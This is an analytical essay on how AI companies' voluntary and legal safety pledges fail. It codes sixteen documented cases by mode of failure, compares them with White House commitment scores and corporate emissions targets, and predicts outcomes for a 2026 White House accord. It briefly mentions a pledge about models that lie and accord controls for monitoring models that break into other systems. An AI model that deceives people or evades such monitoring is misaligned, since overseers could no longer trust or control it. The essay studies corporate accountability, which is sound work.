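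Gallagher replies that if even the most safety-conscious company treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", others will do the same. OpenAI did publish a separate governance framework for regulators five months later, though possibly for its own reasons. New York's law could make very thin documents harder to defend because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. California's law doesn't include that phrase.

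In its December post, Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" when models improve or competition increases. But its own promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, and about two months later it announced that it was dropping that promise. It had usually announced earlier versions of the policy too, when no law required it to. The revision is therefore poor evidence that legal duties make companies more open. It fits the prediction about burdensome, closely watched conditions much better.

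Anthropic may have separated its SB 53 framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy less cleanly than it hoped. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which sounds a lot like the policy. California could argue that the duty to publish and justify changes applies to both documents. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers what Anthropic tells the public about its voluntary policy.

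This side effect makes the law harder to test. If companies put their detailed promises outside the legal document, few promises in that document will be precise enough to break or weaken visibly. The document's promises could then have a very good record while the detailed ones fail elsewhere. A fair test has to follow each promise, including any that the company moves to a voluntary policy.

### Predictions that are true by definition

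An obvious objection is that some of these predictions could not be false. Only a pledge with a date can miss a date, so it is no discovery that dated pledges are the ones that fail by lateness. The objection is right about part of each prediction except the one about costly conditions:

| Feature | True by definition | Needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No version numbers or change log | A change that the page's own log clearly describes is not a quiet edit | Whether companies give notice in some other way when a page has no log |
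| Fixed date | A pledge without a date can't miss one | Whether companies that expect to miss a date announce it beforehand |
| Undefined key term | A company can't adopt a weaker reading if the text allows none | Whether companies prefer a weaker reading to rewriting or ignoring the pledge |
| Costly, closely watched condition | Nothing | Whether companies revise such a pledge openly before they have to meet it |
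| Legal duty to publish changes | A company that fully announces each change makes no quiet edits | Whether companies obey, name what they have weakened, and keep their promises in the document the law covers |

A company that can't meet a 1 June deadline for a report can fail in any of the five ways. It can let the day pass in silence, change "June" to "autumn" in the published pledge, publish an outline and call it the finished report, announce in May that the report will be late, or admit on 2 June that it missed the date. The definition allows all five, so the prediction that silence is the most common can be tested. It would be wrong if most companies announced the delay in May.

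The evidence for the definitional parts is also more mixed than the table suggests. A company may ignore its own change log, and xAI adopted a weaker reading of a number that seemed to leave no room for one. California's law also lets a developer leave a change unannounced for up to 30 days.

The prediction about costly conditions is not true by definition, but an observer could easily make it circular by deciding that a condition was costly because the company dropped it. To avoid this, observers have to judge the cost and the level of attention from evidence that predates the failure. For the promise to pause, they could use Anthropic's early statements about what it would do if its safeguards were not ready, and what critics had already written about the policy. Ideally, one person would score each pledge's features without knowing how it failed, and another would classify the failure.

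The definitional parts are still useful to anyone drafting a pledge, because a definition of "major release" reliably removes some excuses. The empirical part is needed to predict whether the company will then publish its report on time or look for another way to avoid doing so.

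## Testing the predictions on documented cases

Sixteen documented failures at five companies allow a first, rough check of these predictions. The table below codes each pledge for five features and gives its mode of failure. If a pledge failed more than once, the table includes only the first failure.

A pledge is dated if the company had to do something by a set date or within a set period. Its key term is defined if the text describes what the term covers or the ordinary meaning is clear, even if only the company can measure it. A text is versioned if it has version numbers or a change log, and joint if several companies signed it and none can edit it alone. A pledge is burdensome if keeping it would have delayed a product, ruled out a kind of business or used a large share of something scarce. The last feature is whether a law already required the company to publish changes to the document.

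| Pledge | Dated | Term defined | Versioned | Costly | Legal duty | Mode of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military uses | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Quiet edit |
| Google: no AI for weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Quiet edit |
| Google DeepMind: threshold at about double the old pace of AI progress | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Quiet edit |
| xAI: updated framework within three months | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Unannounced non-performance |
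| OpenAI: 20% of compute for superalignment | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Unannounced non-performance |
| Google: explain any outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes | Joint | No | No | Unannounced non-performance |
| Google: publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No | Joint | No | No | Reinterpretation |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reinterpretation |
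| Google: re-evaluate a model after a material improvement | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Reinterpretation |
| xAI: no release of a model that lies half the time | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Reinterpretation |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Announced revision |
| Anthropic: protect weights from sophisticated insiders | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Announced revision |
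| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Announced revision |
| Meta: do not release high-risk models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announced revision |
| OpenAI: keep its requirements whatever competitors do | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Announced revision |
| Anthropic: re-test models at set intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Admitted breach |

This section omits some well-known disputes because the pledge may not have failed. They include the White House commitments that Anthropic deleted from its website, OpenAI's missing report on GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's mission statement. The late safety reports for OpenAI's deep research and xAI's Grok 4 are harder to exclude. The pledges behind them set no deadline, and neither company seems to have explained what it thought its pledge required, so there is no clear date when the delay became a failure.

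### The counts

| Prediction | Pledges with the feature | Pledges without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to unversioned text are quiet edits | 2 of 2 changes | 1 of 6 changes |
| Dated pledges fail by unannounced non-performance | 2 of 3 | 1 of 13 |
| Pledges with an undefined key term fail by reinterpretation | 3 of 5 | 1 of 11 |
| Costly pledges with defined terms fail by announced revision | 3 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
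| Companies with a legal duty announce their changes | 1 of 1 change | 3 of 5 changes |

(The row on legal duties leaves out the two changes for which the duty is unclear or disputed.)

All five comparisons lean the predicted way, but some only barely. The prediction that vague pledges tend to be reinterpreted holds up fairly well. Three of the four reinterpretations involved vague pledges, and if the four were spread at random among the sixteen cases, at least three would fall on the five vague pledges about 6% of the time. Three cases contradict the prediction. xAI reinterpreted a plain percentage, Anthropic openly rewrote its vague standard on insiders, and OpenAI seems to have simply not delivered the computing power it had promised in vague terms.

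Anthropic is the main exception to the prediction about dates, because it admitted that its tests were late. Google also kept quiet about outside testing, though it had missed no date. Including the two late reports left out of the table would add two more undated pledges that failed silently.

Google DeepMind is the one case in six that contradicts the prediction about unversioned text. It loosened a threshold in a versioned framework and called the result sharper. Such exceptions are more common than the table suggests, since Zhu found many unannounced changes in safety frameworks, which are versioned. The table has so few because news stories rarely cover one altered clause in a long policy. Version numbers and change logs probably protect the promises that people remember and do much less for the others.

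The prediction about costly pledges was the least accurate. Four of the seven cases did not go as predicted: OpenAI's ban on military uses, Google's ban on weapons, Google DeepMind's threshold and xAI's limit on lying. Lack of attention does not explain the two bans well, since Google's began with a staff protest and The Intercept had asked OpenAI in 2023 about enforcing its own. In these seven cases, the type of document predicts how a pledge changed better than cost does. Companies announced the change for three of the four pledges in versioned documents, and for none of the three elsewhere.

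Pledges that are both vague and burdensome were predicted to fail mostly by reinterpretation, but the three documented cases each failed in a different way.

The law has hardly been tested. Meta's decision to allow the release of high-risk models with mitigations is the only change that clearly happened when the law required a company to publish it. Companies announced three other changes when no law required them to.

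### Codings that others could dispute

The most important uncertain coding decision is whether to count a threshold as defined when only the company can measure it. Anthropic's promise to pause, Meta's rule on high-risk models and OpenAI's safety requirements all depend on such thresholds. The table codes these thresholds as defined because the documents describe what each one means. A stricter coder would call them undefined. Vague pledges would then fail by reinterpretation in 3 of 8 cases, compared with 1 of 8 for other pledges. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. The prediction about costly pledges would do even worse, because it would lose all three of its successes.

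Several modes are also open to argument:

- Anyone who thinks Google's blog post was sufficient notice would call the end of the weapons ban an announced revision, which would leave one quiet edit in two changes to unversioned text.
- Google's failure over Gemini 3 Deep Think was unannounced non-performance if the mode was already running on a newer model.
- If Anthropic's promise on ASL-4 lapsed with the rewrite of October 2024, the change went unannounced until the change log entry of March 2025.
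- OpenAI's compute pledge has a date, but the date is July 2027. Without that case, one dated pledge in two failed silently.

xAI's framework is a smaller puzzle. The company puts a date on it but seems to give no version number or change log, so the table codes it as unversioned. Someone who accepted the date as a version would have one more reinterpretation in a versioned document and no change in the count of quiet edits.

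### Why the counts mislead

The biggest problem is that outsiders see nearly every announced revision but only some of the silent lapses, and even perfect coding would not fix this. Suppose 100 pledges fail, half silently and half by announcement. If outsiders find 30% of the silent failures and all of the announced ones, they see 15 silent failures among 65, or 23%, when the true share is 50%.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the true share of silent failures from the observed share. Six of the sixteen failures in the table, or 38%, are silent (three quiet edits and three cases of unannounced non-performance). If outsiders found 30% of silent failures and all of the others, there were really 20 silent failures out of 30, or two-thirds. If they found 60%, the true share is half. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so we can't tell from the table how common silent failures are.

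Undercounting is a bigger problem for the predictions because it varies by kind of pledge. Suppose there are 50 failures of dated pledges and 50 of undated ones, and half of each group are silent, so having a date makes no difference. Outsiders find every failure that isn't silent. Because missed dates are easy to spot, they also find 20 of the 25 silent failures among the dated pledges, but only 5 of the 25 among the undated ones. They would then see silence in 20 of 45 dated cases (44%) and 5 of 30 undated ones (17%). This gap would seem to support the prediction about dates, but it comes entirely from silent failures being easier to find when a pledge has a date.

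The bias could go either way for unversioned pages. Quiet edits to them are hard to find, so the real contrast with versioned documents may be stronger than the table shows. But a company that openly changes an ordinary web page rarely makes the news, so the cases most likely to be missing are ones that would count against the prediction.

The small number of companies is another problem. Anthropic accounts for four of the nine versioned pledges and three of the five announced revisions. Without Anthropic, only three changes to versioned text remain, and one of them is a quiet edit. Someone who ignored the features and guessed that Anthropic is always open about its failures and Google never is would be right in all nine cases from the two companies. The features may explain the outcomes, or Anthropic may simply have a habit of writing things down, which would explain both its change logs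 and its announcements.

Comparing pledges within one company partly avoids this problem. OpenAI deleted a ban from a web page without notice but announced its new clause on competitors in a versioned framework. Anthropic also removed the White House commitments from an ordinary page without notice, though the pledge survived. Google made no announcement in either place. Two of the three companies therefore behaved as predicted, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

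The cases are also a poor sample. Journalists and campaigners found most of them, and they look for broken promises that will interest readers. The collection was meant to illustrate five modes of failure, so it contains all five, however common or rare each one is. The features were also coded with the outcomes already known, and anyone who knows that Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause will find it easier to see that promise as burdensome and precise. The best remedy is to start with a full list of promises and track what happens to each one. Two larger studies come closer to doing that.

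### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues started from the text of the eight commitments rather than from known failures. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored sixteen companies on all of them, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its own published documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest.

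| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights seem to differ because Palantir is listed among the companies that scored zero but has full marks in the detailed results. The high score for marking content is inflated because companies that make no images or audio automatically received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

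A low score is weak evidence that a company broke its promise. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, had committed to internal and external security testing before release. Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence of internal testing at only one of the eight, Nvidia, and of external testing at four. It is hard to believe that the other seven, all established technology companies, released AI systems without any internal security testing.

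The exception is public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. A company that published nothing broke that promise, provided the commitment covered its model. The sixteen companies earned 72 of the 112 available points, which leaves 40 gaps. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five published adequate safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, so this pattern suggests that the companies mostly published what served them commercially. Some of the 40 gaps are probably not failures, though, because a company such as Inflection could argue that it had never released a model powerful enough for the July 2023 text to cover.

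The scores don't show how any of the pledges failed, because the researchers recorded only whether evidence existed by the end of 2024, not whether a company had explained why it was missing. They do give two examples of companies that claimed credit by reading a commitment generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, although public reporting was a separate commitment. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Both look like reinterpretations of vague promises, and neither got as much news coverage as the cases in the table.

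The vague wording was also a main source of disagreement between the scorers, according to Wang and colleagues, who ask, for example, what would count as satisfactory protection of children. Two careful researchers with a shared rubric initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so a company can easily find a reading that suits it.

### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

The best evidence on silent lapse comes from climate policy. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The study used company disclosures to CDP, which collects environmental data in a standard form. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions of a given type.

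| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company had set it in an earlier year and did not report the result by 2021. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives Finnair as an example. The airline's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its 2020 target but included new ones for 2025 and 2045.

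Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones, and as a group they had cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But among those with an absolute target, which limits total emissions, 63% would have missed it according to their own figures. If the same was true of all 320, about 200 companies missed their targets and never reported it, more than twice the 88 recorded misses. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the vanished targets dropped out in 2020.

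The 88 companies that reported a missed target to CDP were less open elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, all about targets they had met.

News coverage was even more lopsided, with reports on three of the 88 missed targets and none of the 320 that disappeared. All three companies (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had admitted the failure in their own reports. A researcher who collected cases from newspapers would have found only these three and might have concluded that companies are honest about missing their targets. This is the same detection problem as in the invented example, but much more severe.

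Companies also had little reason to be candid. Jiang and colleagues found that environmental ratings and the tone of media coverage improved when companies announced targets, and found no significant penalty when they missed them. Investors may have penalized FedEx and Kraft Heinz for their honesty. Their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected around the time of the articles, though two companies can't establish much, and other news could have moved the prices.

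In the study, targets disappeared less often at companies whose emissions received more press coverage, which fits the idea that attention makes it harder to drop a target silently. But they disappeared more often in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. The higher rate in those countries counts against the prediction that legal duties lead companies to announce their changes. It doesn't refute the prediction, because those laws required general disclosure, whereas California's law requires notice of a change. Countries with such laws also differ from the others in many ways.

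The comparison with AI works best for pledges with a date and a measurable result, such as xAI's deadline or OpenAI's share of computing power. It is much less useful for a promise to pause under some future condition, which has no due date. The detection rate of 3 in 88 will not carry over to AI. Outsiders probably notice a far larger share of AI companies' failures, because watchdogs and reporters follow a handful of these companies closely, while few people followed Gildan Activewear's emissions. Still, nearly a third of those emissions targets disappeared even though they had numbers, dates and a standard reporting form. Most AI pledges have none of these, so companies have probably let some lapse without anyone noticing.

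### The accord of September 2026

We can write down the predictions for a new set of pledges before anyone knows the results. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

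*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the two-page accord, companies "should" set up four layers of control. First, the company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour and make sure they don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team would check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board would receive reports from everyone involved.

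The accord had no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it also provides for no public authority to receive reports. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

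On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines to the agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, since outsiders can now tell when a company is late. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire one on 30 December and receive the report in 2029 without missing a deadline.

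Press accounts differ on how firm the commitments are. In Stan's list, which follows the White House's statement, "aim to" applies only to the board committee meeting. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out all the measures. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) uses "must", even for the board meeting. If Faisal is right, a company could miss every date and argue that it had only promised to try. The predictions below follow Stan's list because it is the most specific.

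All five commitments have dates. Their text is joint, so it is nearly impossible for one company to edit it quietly. Announced revisions are also unlikely, because no law requires notice of a change and a company could meet all five commitments without delaying a product. A company that falls short will therefore mostly choose between letting the commitment lapse silently and interpreting it generously. Its choice should depend on whether it already has something it can point to as compliance.

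| Commitment | Deadline | What is undefined | Predicted mode if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | How separate the team must be from the people it checks | Reinterpretation |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end | Unannounced non-performance |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover | Unannounced non-performance |
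| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is | Reinterpretation |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | What makes the committee independent | Unannounced non-performance, if it is a failure at all |

Large AI companies already employ people who work on safety, so a company is more likely to count an existing group as its team than to admit that it has none. That would be fair if the group checks other people's work, but it would be a weaker reading of the accord if the staff who run the controls also certify them. Companies will probably treat internal standards the same way. Any company with some written rules can declare that they meet the minimum, particularly as nobody else has to see them.

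Hiring an auditor is a single event that either happens or doesn't. If contract talks run into January, the company will probably say nothing and sign later. It could also start calling a firm that already tests its models its auditor. That would be a reinterpretation, and it would count against the prediction in the table if the firm had not been asked to assess the company's controls.

The roadmap is the easiest to check because the company has to announce it. xAI's late safety framework, the closest precedent, appeared without an apology, and a late roadmap probably would too. Faisal reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, and that the year-end roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company could also fail by reinterpreting the pledge, publishing two pages on time that mention both subjects but commit it to nothing.

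The board meeting pledge is the weakest of the five. The phrase "aim to" lets a company miss the date without clearly breaking its word, and board committees meet in private, so the public would most likely never hear about a missed meeting.

To score this fairly, someone should put the same written questions to all six companies on 1 January and 1 February, whether or not anyone has accused them of a failure. That gives 30 outcomes, 18 in the first round and 12 in the second, without relying on the press to find the failures. If a company doesn't answer, its roadmap can still count as missing, because the company promised to announce one. For the other four commitments, silence could mean that the company did the work without publicising it, so those outcomes should count as unknown. The White House scores have the same ambiguity.

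The predictions would be in doubt if most companies that expect to miss a date announce it beforehand, or if companies without a proper safety team admit that they lack one. But even a clear result will be modest evidence. If a fifth of the commitments fail, there will be six new cases, from companies that already account for most of the old ones. The outcomes may also be linked, because the task force and the companies will now communicate through one industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal. If the group negotiated in the last week of December to give all the companies a later deadline, that would count as one announced revision rather than six.
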